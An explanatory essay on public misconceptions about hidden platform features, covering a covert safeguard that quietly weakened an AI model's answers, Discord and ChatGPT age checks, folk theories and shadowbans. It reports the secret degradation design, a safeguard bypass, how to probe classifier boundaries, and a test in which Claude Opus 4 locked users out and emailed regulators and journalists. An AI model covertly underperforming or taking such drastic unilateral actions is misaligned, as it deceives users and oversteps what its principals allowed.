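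### The hidden safeguard

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss each new safeguard but left out one that it described in the 319-page system card. Willison (2026), the software developer who had written about OpenAI's watermark, quoted the passage the next day. Anthropic was limiting Fable's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips.

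This safeguard would produce no notice and no fallback. Fable would still answer, but less effectively. The card named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding instructions the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
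- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small add-on, so that it behaves differently on certain tasks.

Anthropic explained that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. It also noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Elsewhere in the card, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it said it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the reduced help with frontier models.

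Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It could therefore have little effect on the public and still seriously affect the few groups it was aimed at. If those organizations used Fable as much as the average customer, they would account for at most 0.1% of traffic, and the safeguard would affect at least 30% of what they sent. If they used it ten times as much as average, the share would still be at least 3%.

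### The protest and the reversal

The protest began within hours. Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026) that the critics included both opponents of Anthropic's closed models and safety specialists who usually sided with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

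Anthropic reversed course about two days after the launch. It told reporters it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and published a revised system card on 11 June. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

Willison also reproduced Anthropic's account of the tradeoff. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said it had chosen one so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

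If a notice appears whenever a classifier triggers, an attacker can use it to find the classifier's boundary. Given a thousand versions of one request, ordered from harmless to plainly forbidden, the attacker can try the middle version, discard half the list, and repeat. This takes about ten tries, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The attacker can then work just on the permitted side of the boundary. An operator who expects this has to move the boundary well into harmless territory, so the classifier flags more innocent requests.

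Without a notice, the user would have to judge whether each answer was worse than it should be. This is slow, but a rival laboratory could perhaps manage it by running the same task hundreds of times and comparing the results with another model's. An individual researcher would find it much harder, so the hidden design may have most reliably misled the users who posed the least threat.

A spokesperson told Sharon Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. The revised section on new safeguards includes no estimate of how many requests the visible version stops, so outsiders can't tell how many false positives this added.

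### Accurate criticism and mistakes

Most of the prominent critics described the design correctly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, quoted the passage at length in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even though they seemed oversensitive, but objected to a model becoming less capable without his knowledge. He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did two days later. He praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

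Testing by outsiders was another real problem. Lambert pointed out that the public might not get the benchmark scores Anthropic advertised, because Opus 4.8 would answer some of the questions. Testers can count and exclude the switched answers when fallbacks are visible. But a team measuring how well Fable could build a training system would have had no way to separate the model's ability from the hidden safeguard's effect. A low score could have meant that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI development or that the safeguard was working. Anthropic had given the evaluation group METR access for testing, but researchers without such an arrangement depended on the public model.

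Some objections remained after the reversal. Willison welcomed the visible notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Howard's complaint about unequal access applies equally to a visible restriction. A heading in the revised card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which fits the critics' view that they protected Anthropic's business, though it may only refer to the rule against building competing models. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could legitimately refuse this help for safety or competitive reasons, and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusal.

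Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly said that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. According to the original card, Fable would not fall back to a different model. The difference affects what a user could check, because even a secret fallback would give them the ordinary output of a known model.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked that Fable would say "I'm becoming a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The hidden safeguard described in the card was narrower and should not have affected a small model that reads brain scans, since that is not a frontier language model. Fable's visible biology filter might well have stopped the medical side of the project. Still, classifiers make mistakes, and a medical researcher caught by a hidden one would have had no way to find out. Neyshabur exaggerated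 the documented scope, but because the safeguard was hidden, users could not confirm that its scope was as narrow as Anthropic said.

"Sabotage" was also a strong word for what the card described. The card said that answers would be less effective, but not whether they would contain deliberate errors or just be less insightful, so people could reasonably fear deliberate errors.

Distillation, or copying Fable's answers to train a rival model, had its own classifier with a visible fallback from the first day. The hidden safeguard covered requests for Fable's help with engineering. The two measures are easy to confuse because both hindered people who were building rival models. Mowshowitz made a smaller mistake when he listed three triggers for the revised system and left out distillation.

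None of these errors seems to have been necessary for the reversal. Anthropic's own words were enough to cause the outrage. The company kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, which answered the main informed complaint.

### The export-control suspension

On 12 June, one day after revising the card, Anthropic suspended access to Fable for all users. The US government had placed export controls on Fable and Mythos that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Someone who had followed the protest might have wrongly connected the suspension to the revision. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

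The order concerned a visible safeguard, not the hidden one. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity protections and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models, found that several weaker ones could do the same, and argued that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work within the safety margin.

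Even so, it trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Programmers who found Fable stricter in July than in June were therefore probably right, and the cause was a government's worry about missed threats.

### Fewer biology fallbacks

Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguard on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. After the change, questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should usually reach Fable. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable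 for most professional biology research.

The complaint behind this change was correct, and Anthropic had conceded it at launch. Users said the filter stopped harmless questions, and it did.

Anthropic did not report how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It said only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could help or hurt. The number of misses can't be worked out from the 85% drop in fallbacks, which could be the same whether the classifier misses no dangerous questions or several. Suppose people sent 10,000 biology questions, 20 of them dangerous, and the old classifier flagged 9,000, including all 20. An 85% cut leaves 1,350 flags. If those still include all 20 dangerous questions, the new classifier is better. If they include only 15, five dangerous questions now reach the stronger model.

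Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the miss rate private, since publishing it would give attackers an idea of how many attempts they need. But users, who can see that the filter interrupts them less often, have no comparable way to notice that it has let something dangerous through.

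## Age checks and mistaken beliefs about who must prove their age

Operators hear mostly about adults whom an age check wrongly blocks, because children whom it wrongly lets through rarely complain. They also hear from people who dislike what a check requires, which varies greatly by method. In February 2026 many Discord users expected to have to submit a face scan or an ID, although the company planned to judge most users' ages from their account records.

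### How the methods work

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driver's license and usually takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. The vendor running the check then tells the website whether the person is an adult. The vendor could identify the user if it kept the name, face and document number it handled. Discord uses a vendor called k-ID, which Discord says deletes the ID and the selfie as soon as it has confirmed the user's age.

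Facial age estimation software, trained on faces of known age, estimates a person's age from a picture without trying to identify them. If the software runs on the phone, only the result leaves the device, but if it runs on a server, the vendor receives the picture and could in principle match it with other photographs of the same person. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* describes its video selfie check as running on the phone. The selfie that accompanies an ID scan is different, because k-ID uses it to check that the document belongs to the user. Someone who has read that selfies never leave the phone could easily miss this distinction.

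A credit card can serve as an age check because card issuers generally give accounts only to adults. On Discord, k-ID passes the card details to the payment company Stripe, which may place a temporary charge of less than 50 cents. Stripe and the bank can connect the check to a named cardholder, while Discord receives only the result. Discord says in its general privacy answer that the underlying data is deleted after a check, but it mentions in its credit card instructions that Stripe keeps limited financial records. A user who read only the general answer would wrongly believe that no data from a card check is kept.

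Account inference uses information the service already has, such as how long an account has existed. Users don't have to submit anything new, so this is the least noticeable method. The service still draws a new conclusion about the person, and it may already have their email address, phone number or payment details.

With cryptographic proof of age, a government or bank, rather than the website, checks a person's age once and puts a signed credential on their phone. In a simple version, the issuer makes a separate entry for each fact, such as the name, the birth date and "over 18: yes". It adds a random number to each entry and computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if even one character changes. Then it signs the list of hashes. To prove their age, the user shows the website the signed list, the "over 18" entry and that entry's random number. The website hashes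 the entry with its random number, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. It can't work out the other entries without their random numbers.

However, the signed list is unique to that credential, so two websites that compared records could recognize the same person, and the issuer could name them. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a validly signed list containing "over 18: yes", without showing the list or the signature. The website learns only that the person is over 18 and can't use the proof to connect two visits. Someone still has to check a document or similar record to issue the credential, so this method doesn't help an adult who has neither.

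| Method | What leaves the user | Who could link the check to a named person |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Images of an ID and usually a face | The vendor, if it keeps the images |
| Facial estimation on a server | An image of a face | The vendor, if it keeps the image and can match it |
| Facial estimation on the device | An age or age group | The service, if the account already identifies the user |
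| Credit card | Card details | The payment company and the bank |
| Account inference | Nothing new | The service, if the account already identifies the user |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof of being over 18 | Nobody, from the proof alone |

The table applies only if everyone follows the published design. A user can't see whether a vendor deletes an image, so two people who agree on every row may still disagree about whether to upload a passport.

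### What a safety margin costs young adults

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six companies' age-estimation programs on millions of official photographs. On visa photos, estimates were off by an average of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

With errors of this size, a website that admits everyone who looks 18 or older will let in many children. Operators can add a safety margin by admitting only people whose estimated age is well above 18, but this also excludes some young adults.

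Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. A mean absolute error of 3.1 years then corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 × √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. If the website requires an estimate of at least 25, a 22-year-old passes only if the software overestimates their age by at least three years. That is 3 / 3.9, or about 0.77 standard deviations above the average, so about 22% of 22-year-olds pass and 78% fail.

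| Lowest estimate admitted | 17-year-olds let through | 19-year-olds turned away | 22-year-olds turned away | 30-year-olds turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 15% | 70% | 40% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 94% | 78% | 10% |

People who fail a face scan usually have to try another method, so a 19-year-old who is told to "scan your face or upload an ID" may end up doing both. A 40-year-old will usually pass on the first try and may not understand why others object.

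More accurate software would greatly reduce the problem. The British vendor Yoti has reported errors of little more than a year for teenagers. If the mean error in this example fell by half, a website could lower the threshold from 25 to 21 and still let through only 2% of 17-year-olds. It would then turn away about 30% of 22-year-olds instead of 78%.

### How an account suggests an age

According to SecurityLab's *Discord теперь сам решает, взрослый вы или подросток* (2026), Discord's model uses how old an account is, its connected communities, servers and games, and its overall activity. (A server is Discord's name for a group with its own channels.) It does not use message content, calls, uploaded files, names or profile descriptions. The model estimates the probability that the account belongs to an adult, using data from a long period rather than a single day, and classifies the account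 only when its confidence is high enough.

Discord places each account in an adult group, a teenage group for ages 13 to 17, or an "unconfirmed" group, where new accounts begin. Teenagers can still message friends and join ordinary servers and calls, but they can't open age-restricted servers or speak in Stage channels, which can broadcast a voice to a large audience. Discord blurs flagged pictures from their friends and blocks those from strangers.

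Users whose age is unconfirmed face nearly the same limits as teenagers, but Discord by default lets members of any server that unconfirmed users join see their profiles. It shows teenagers' profiles by default only to friends and members of small servers. A 14-year-old with a new account could therefore start with a more visible profile than one whom the model has recognized as a teenager.

Discord says its model is as accurate as biometric methods can be. That claim is hard to interpret without a threshold and an error rate, since the accuracy of a facial age estimate depends on the person's age and the cutoff the operator sets.

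The gaming platform Roblox also combines several signals to estimate age, and its engineers describe calibration as one of two difficulties. A model's confidence should match how often it is right, so about nine in ten accounts given a 90% chance of being an adult's should belong to adults. Roblox (2026) prefers a predictable score to a slightly more accurate one, because it can then require more evidence before restricting someone.

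The other difficulty is that Roblox trains its model on people who have completed a strong age check, and they aren't typical users. The model may therefore detect willingness to take a check as well as adulthood. Adults who avoid checks on principle may be underrepresented in the training data, and they are likely to be the angriest if the model mistakes them for teenagers.

### What the 90% figure meant

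The dispute over Discord's plan goes back to a breach at its customer-service contractor, which Discord disclosed in October 2025. The roughly 70,000 ID photos at risk came from age appeals, so they belonged to people whose age the ordinary process had not settled. Discord says that the vendors for its regular checks were not involved in the breach and that it no longer works with the contractor. That correction is relevant, but the breach also showed that ID documents can accumulate in an appeals process that most users never think about.

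When Discord announced worldwide age checks on 9 February 2026, it presented them as a default teenage setting for everyone, which adults could leave by proving their age. The announcement also mentioned an automatic age-prediction model, but the default setting was easier to remember. Within days, the company clarified that it wasn't requiring everyone to scan their face or upload an ID. PC Gamer drily told readers who didn't want to give Discord their data that they had probably given it enough already. Biometric Update reported that the clarification raised new questions about the prediction model and that users were looking for alternatives.

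On 24 February Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, postponed the launch and said that over 90% of users would not have to prove their age. People could easily take this to mean that the model recognizes 90% of adults. A note on Discord's original announcement encouraged that reading by saying that the company would determine these users' ages automatically. In the longer post, Discord attributed the figure only partly to the model, explaining that most people never open age-restricted content or change the default safety settings.

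The difference matters to people who want age-restricted content. Suppose 40 of every 100 users want it, and the model identifies 31 of them as adults. Discord then asks the other nine to prove their age. It can truthfully say that 91% of users won't have to, but more than a fifth of those who want restricted content will. Discord has over 200 million monthly users, so even 5% would be more than 10 million people.

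Redact's *Discord Tested Age Verification Vendor Persona* says that Persona, a vendor Discord tried in Britain and then rejected, processed data on its servers and kept it for several days, while Discord was telling users worldwide that video selfies never left their devices. Redact sells privacy software, so it has an interest in publicizing privacy failures, but Discord's new rule that facial estimation must run on the device confirms that Persona's process differed from what Discord had promised. Users in the British test had good reason to doubt that promise, though any who assumed that Persona would handle every check worldwide were mistaken.

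### Five promises and what became of them

Vishnevskiy promised to expand globally only after meeting five conditions. The company had met most of them by 22 September, when it announced the revised launch.

| Promise in February | What Discord delivered |
|---|---|
| More ways to prove age | Credit cards, age ranges from Apple and Google, passports in Google Wallet, and a reusable AgeKey |
| Details of every vendor, and facial estimation only on the device | A public vendor list, an explanation of each method, and on-device video selfies |
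| A channel option for spoilers and sensitive topics | Spoiler channels, in July |
| A technical explanation of the age model | The kinds of signal and the excluded data, but only a vague statement about errors |
| Figures on age checks in transparency reports | How many people it asked and which methods they used, for three countries |

The first promise changed how users can prove their age. Apple and Google can tell Discord a user's age range without sharing the exact birthdate. With Google Wallet, Discord receives the age result and the country that issued the passport. AgeKey lets people reuse one check at several services. Users have less choice of company than of method, though, because k-ID provides the card check, the video selfie, the ID scan and AgeKey. Not every method is available in every region or on every device.

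The protest may not be the only reason Discord added these options. In February the company said it was already developing alternatives, including credit cards. In September it wrote that face estimation and ID scans had been the only methods it planned in February, and that it had added others because of feedback. The September account makes Discord look more responsive, but the February statement suggests that some of the new methods would have arrived anyway.

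Some communities had marked channels as adults-only just to warn members about plot details, politics or heavy conversations. *Spoiler alert* (Horne, 2026) explains that communities can now use spoiler channels, which show members the channel's name and topic before they choose to enter. Fewer servers should therefore need an age restriction.

Discord's promise of a technical explanation is the hardest to judge. AppleInsider had pointed out in February that experts couldn't independently check the model's accuracy or false positives without documentation. By the relaunch, users could find out what kinds of information the model used and what it ignored. But adults can't tell from the phrase "small percent" on Discord's help page how likely a mistake is, and researchers can't use it to test whether mistakes are more likely for some groups than others.

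The transparency data are also incomplete. Discord (2026) calls its report, which covers Brazil, the United Kingdom and Australia, a first step. The report's list of new figures leaves out the third one Discord had promised, which would best test the 90% claim: how often automated systems made a user's action unnecessary.

### The reaction in September

Discord led its relaunch post with the 90% claim. The next day, *Discord Pushes Age Checks With AI Facial Scans Despite User Resistance* (Killian, 2026) still reported that the company was introducing age verification "for all users". That phrase is as ambiguous as EFF's was in February, and the headline's emphasis on facial scans would leave many readers with the old misunderstanding.

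Software faults then kept some adults who had already verified their age out of age-restricted servers and made accounts show different statuses on different devices. GamesRadar+'s *Discord admits it's taking gambling sponsors* reports that Discord responded with a sarcastic post about bugs in an "extremely popular age assurance update". The post had 5.6 million views when the article was written. WinFuture's *Discord-Altersprüfung* (2026) reports that users retaliated by drawing Wumpus, Discord's mascot, in violent scenes.

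Discord fixed these faults, but they must have made its explanation harder to believe. An adult who saw "unconfirmed" on an old version of the app could reasonably conclude that the age model had failed, even if the model had placed them correctly and the app had failed to display the result. WinFuture reports that many people were put in the wrong group, but a user had no reliable way to tell a wrong estimate from a display error.

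Discord also confirmed that it was accepting advertisements from gambling companies. The timing made the age checks look self-serving to some users. Discord says it uses age results to keep adult advertisements away from teenagers, not to target advertising. It does let advertisers target broad age ranges, but it determines users' ages for this from separate information, such as the age a user declared.

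Reviewers disagreed about how much had changed since February. GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway* argues that Vishnevskiy never promised a substantial redesign and that much of the new system matched his earlier description. SecurityLab emphasizes that the February plan started nearly everyone on teenage settings. Both have a point. The plan always included automatic estimates with checks as a backup, but the added methods matter a lot to someone who doesn't want to verify their age with their face or an ID.

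### Objections that survive a correct explanation

An adult may know that they probably won't need an ID and still dislike the system. One AppleInsider writer accepted that Discord's plan didn't require every user to verify their age, but he still called it bad and preferred to trust Apple with his identity rather than many vendors. Discord later started using Apple's age ranges, which partly addresses his objection but doesn't help people who distrust Apple. People using other devices would have to choose another method.

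Documents can still leak even if few people need a document check. EFF warned of leaks, citing the platforms' closed software and limited audits. Discord's main reply is that it doesn't receive the documents and its vendors delete them. Deletion greatly reduces the number of pictures an intruder could steal at once, but users can't verify that it happens, and an intruder already in a vendor's systems could steal pictures before the vendor deletes them.

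Age checks also raise concerns about anonymity. Discord says that vendors can't connect a check to a Discord account, and that Discord learns a user's age group but not their identity. If the system works as described, a member of a support group for abuse survivors can confirm their age without giving Discord their name. They may still stay away because they can't be sure that it works that way. This chilling effect depends on what people believe, but their belief may be a sensible estimate of risk rather than a misconception.

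Some adults can't prove their age because they have no passport, credit card or suitable phone. Offering more ways to check age makes this group smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Discord replies that nobody needs to confirm their age to keep their account, friends, messages and ordinary servers. That is enough for many people, but not for someone whose main community is in an age-restricted server.

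Others object that inferring age from behavior is itself profiling. Membership in certain servers can suggest a person's health, sexuality or politics, even if nobody reads their messages. Discord answers that no single server determines an age group, and that the model uses the same kinds of account signals as its systems against spam and raids. So the data collection isn't new, but it remains an open question whether people who accepted one use of the data should have to accept another. A company can avoid collecting IDs by inferring more from behavior, which some people may consider the most private method and others the most intrusive.

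### Britain keeps its checks

British users have fewer ways to avoid a check. Since 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use highly effective methods to keep children away from it. Discord therefore restricts the settings on all British accounts until the user confirms they are an adult.

The belief that "everyone needs an ID" is wrong in Britain too. The law there doesn't require everyone to prove their age to use the internet, and a British Discord user can keep messaging friends and joining ordinary servers without an age check. But to someone who met checks on several sites in one week, it could feel as if everyone had to prove their age.

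Opposition was immediate. A petition to repeal the act gathered more than 500,000 signatures, and Proton, a VPN provider, reported that sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400% as the rules took effect. According to the regulator Ofcom, daily VPN use roughly doubled, then fell part of the way back. These figures don't measure misunderstanding, because some people may have wanted to avoid the checks precisely because they understood them, and others may have been worried about privacy in general.

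The petition also covered more than age checks. It described the act's scope as too broad and a potential burden on small forums about hobbies such as trains or video games. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signer thought an age check would do.

The government replied within days that it had no plans to repeal the act. Members of Parliament debated the petition in December 2025, but the duty stayed in force. Soon after the rules began, YouGov found that about seven in ten Britons supported them, although most doubted they would work. So the protesters were numerous but still a minority, and many supporters didn't expect the checks to stop every child.

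Discord could postpone its worldwide plan because it had chosen the timing itself, but the law required its British checks, so it kept them throughout. A correct belief about these duties can quickly become outdated, as happened in Brazil. In February Discord listed Brazil with Britain and Australia as places where it couldn't yet rely on its own model. Its later Brazilian help page says the model places users automatically.

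### ChatGPT's guess about age

OpenAI also chose to estimate age before asking for proof. It announced the plan in September 2025 and began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If it predicts that someone is under 18, or its confidence is too low, ChatGPT applies settings for teenagers, which limit material such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and depictions of self-harm.

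An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can prove their age through Persona, the vendor that Discord had rejected. OpenAI reserves this more intrusive check for people who want to correct a mistake they did not cause.

OpenAI's help pages list the general topics of a person's conversations among the signals that ChatGPT may use to estimate age. People who know Discord's system may assume that ChatGPT's also ignores what they write. Using these topics doesn't mean that an employee reads the chats. A single question is unlikely to determine the estimate because the model uses patterns over time, though an adult who asks for help with algebra homework might worry about looking like a pupil.

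The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure doesn't measure how many adults it mistook for minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system misses 12 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. It would restrict 88 teenagers and 45 adults, so about a third of the restricted users would be adults. Many adults could then truthfully complain that they had been misclassified, even though the system had classified 95% of adults correctly.

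OpenAI could identify more teenagers by requiring greater confidence before treating someone as an adult. If that halved the number of missed teenagers to six but doubled the number of wrongly flagged adults to 90, nearly half of the restricted users would be adults. OpenAI applies teenage settings in doubtful cases, so it already accepts that some adults will be wrongly restricted. In December 2025 it postponed a planned adult mode, which would allow erotic conversations, saying it wanted to improve age prediction first. Mistaking a teenager for an adult would matter more once adults could have such conversations.

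Some adults complained that ChatGPT was treating them like children. OpenAI had already heard the same complaint about its safety routing. An answer may now also be unusually cautious because the system has estimated that the user is a teenager. Users who suspect a wrong estimate can check their account settings, which show whether teenage protections apply, but those who don't know that OpenAI estimates their age have no reason to look.

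ChatGPT was still estimating users' ages in September 2026. SecurityLab compared its system with Discord's that month and noted that it required further proof only when necessary.

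## How misconceptions form and spread

People who can't see how a feature works usually explain it by comparing it with something they already know, then pass on a shorter version of their conclusion. The comparison may be wrong, and the shorter version often leaves out the conditions under which the conclusion was true.

### Folk models

Researchers call these homemade explanations folk models or folk theories. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed 33 American computer users and identified eight models, four of viruses and four of hackers. Some interviewees thought hackers pursued only rich or important targets, and concluded that they needed little protection. Their reasoning was sound, but their initial belief was false because many attackers take over ordinary home computers in bulk.

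Wash and Rader followed this up in *Too Much Knowledge* by surveying a large representative sample of American internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they protected themselves.

People form similar theories about software that ranks or recommends things. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) reports that most Facebook users once didn't know the company filtered their news feed, and that some were angry when researchers showed them the missing posts. It also describes an experiment in which people were more satisfied with their feed after getting controls that did nothing, so a false belief can make a system more popular. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) describes a study in which some Spotify listeners imagined the recommendation software as a social being that watched them, and others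 as a machine they could train. If Spotify added a safety filter, the first group would probably be quicker to see it as surveillance.

People often understand chatbots by comparing them to a more familiar tool, the search engine. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research in which users assumed that ChatGPT finds its answers the way a search engine does, and a survey in which many were wrong about what happens when they delete data or opt out of training. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) had several ideas about ChatGPT's memory feature, including that it lasted for only one conversation and that it became part of the model's training data. The first belief may lead people to reveal too much, and the second may make them fear that their secrets will appear in answers to strangers.

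In the 12-country survey by Herbert and colleagues, respondents were generally uncertain, but in some or all countries they clearly agreed with a few statements that the researchers consider wrong.

| Statement | Where people clearly agreed | The researchers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link can infect a PC | All 12 countries | With current software, a click alone is rarely enough |
| HTTPS, which encrypts a connection, means a website is trustworthy | India | Fraudsters can use HTTPS too |
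| Online banking requires two login steps so that the connection is encrypted | Germany and Saudi Arabia | The second step confirms who the user is |
| Public Wi-Fi makes it easy to infect a device | China | Up-to-date protection usually prevents this |

The banking answer is an example of people fitting a new feature to an old idea. They knew that encryption protects bank accounts, so they assumed that an extra security step was more encryption.

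The first row is debatable. The statement was only that a link *can* infect a PC, and the researchers accept that this happens in rare, sophisticated attacks, so a careful expert could agree with the statement and be counted as mistaken. That may partly explain why people with professional IT experience held slightly more misconceptions on five of the eight topics, though the differences were under a tenth of a standard deviation.

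People who looked for security information also held slightly more misconceptions on most topics. Herbert and colleagues suspect that the available information is confusing. Confused people may also look for more information, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. Country was generally the strongest predictor of misconceptions. People who thought nobody would want their data also tended to be wrong more often, much like those in Wash's interviews who thought hackers wanted only important targets.

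Folk theories can improve when users compare what they have noticed. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how people test their theories against experience and refine them, although the theories seldom become fully accurate because users can't see the software.

### Guessing about a hidden system

Reddit sometimes shadowbans users, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling them. Users can check by posting in r/ShadowBan, a forum where a bot replies with their status. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such checks over ten years. Only 3.4% came from people who were shadowbanned. In a survey of 500 people who had checked, the most common reason was that their posts got less response than they expected (16%). Others had noticed a removed post or an unrelated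 technical fault.

Some of the other 96.6%, who had no shadowban, were still right that nobody could see what they had written, because Reddit also secretly removes single posts. Even with only a 3.4% chance of revealing a shadowban, a one-minute check is worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise waste more than half an hour on invisible posts.

Because Reddit does not notify everyone it bans, users whose posts get little response for a week cannot tell whether they have been shadowbanned. Suchow and colleagues point out that a platform could change users' suspicions just by announcing whether it uses shadowbans, but this works only if users believe the announcement.

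Users sometimes have good reason to doubt a platform's account of its own moderation. Twitter denied shadowbanning and blamed some restrictions on bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), a study of more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles, found that restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with each other. Random bugs should have scattered the restrictions more evenly.

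A similar suspicion about TikTok held up less well. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, one side of a dispute seemed to reach far fewer people, with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ that such a gap would arise by chance. But they had read the typical video about 99 times, and repeated readings of the same video are not independent. When they compared accounts instead of readings, the gap disappeared.

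The remaining pattern was due to the size of the accounts and the language they posted in. The study can't rule out a small effect or the demotion of particular posts. Ordinary users rely on an even simpler comparison. In an American survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, users most often diagnosed a shadowban by noticing a drop in engagement.

A user whose views fall can't tell whether their platform is more like Twitter or TikTok. When outsiders can't check a system's design, they have to rely on what they know of the company, so even a wrong guess may be reasonable. Anthropic gave its customers more reason for suspicion when it put a hidden safeguard into Fable 5, so a user who now gets a poor answer may reasonably blame another hidden safeguard, even if they are wrong.

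### How a story loses its conditions

A misconception usually gets simpler as it spreads. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people changed them to fit what they already thought of the risk. Conditions are easy to drop because a sentence still makes sense without them. A small change turns the warning "A government could make Apple search for other pictures" into a report that Apple already searches for them.

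The slogan "chat control" continued to suggest compulsory scanning of encrypted messages after the proposal had changed, and campaigners have little reason to give up a widely recognized name. Companies that sell privacy tools also benefit when age checks sound frightening. That is a reason to check their claims, but some are accurate, such as Redact's criticism of Discord's British test.

Genuine screenshots of a safety filter's mistakes can mislead people about how often it makes them. Suppose a filter handles 10 million requests a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000. That is 1,000 mistakes a day, and if 1% of the affected users post a screenshot, ten new screenshots appear daily. A filter with ten times as many mistakes would also produce ten if only 0.1% of affected users posted. The screenshots show that the filter makes mistakes, but viewers can't estimate the error rate from them,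 partly because people don't post the millions of requests that went through normally.

AI summaries can drop conditions as well. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts. Most of the ten models tested tended to state findings more broadly than the original texts did. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models may do better, but people were already using the older ones to follow the news.

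False stories can also spread faster than true ones. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The study included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, which were probably more dramatic than a misconception about where a phone stores a selfie.

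Corrections often arrive after most of the sharing is over. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed corrections. After X displayed a correction, reposts were nearly half lower than expected without one, but over a post's whole life the reduction was only a little more than a tenth. The study didn't measure how many readers changed their minds.

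### Claude Opus 4 and the authorities

In May 2025 many people came to believe that Anthropic had built an AI model to report its users to the authorities, because they mistook a finding from a safety test for a safety measure.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, testers gave the model evidence of egregious wrongdoing, access to a command line, and standing instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under these combined conditions, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police.

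The published example took place at a simulated drug company. The model had instructions to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a simple question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. It emailed the US drug regulator and copied in a news organization before the simulated user could intervene.

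Anthropic also looked for surprising, high-impact actions in 414 test conversations per model, and found them in 58 conversations with Opus 4 and 45 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The count covered many kinds of action, and the testers had designed the conversations to provoke bad behavior, but someone could easily misread the Opus 4 result as a 14% chance that Claude will report its user.

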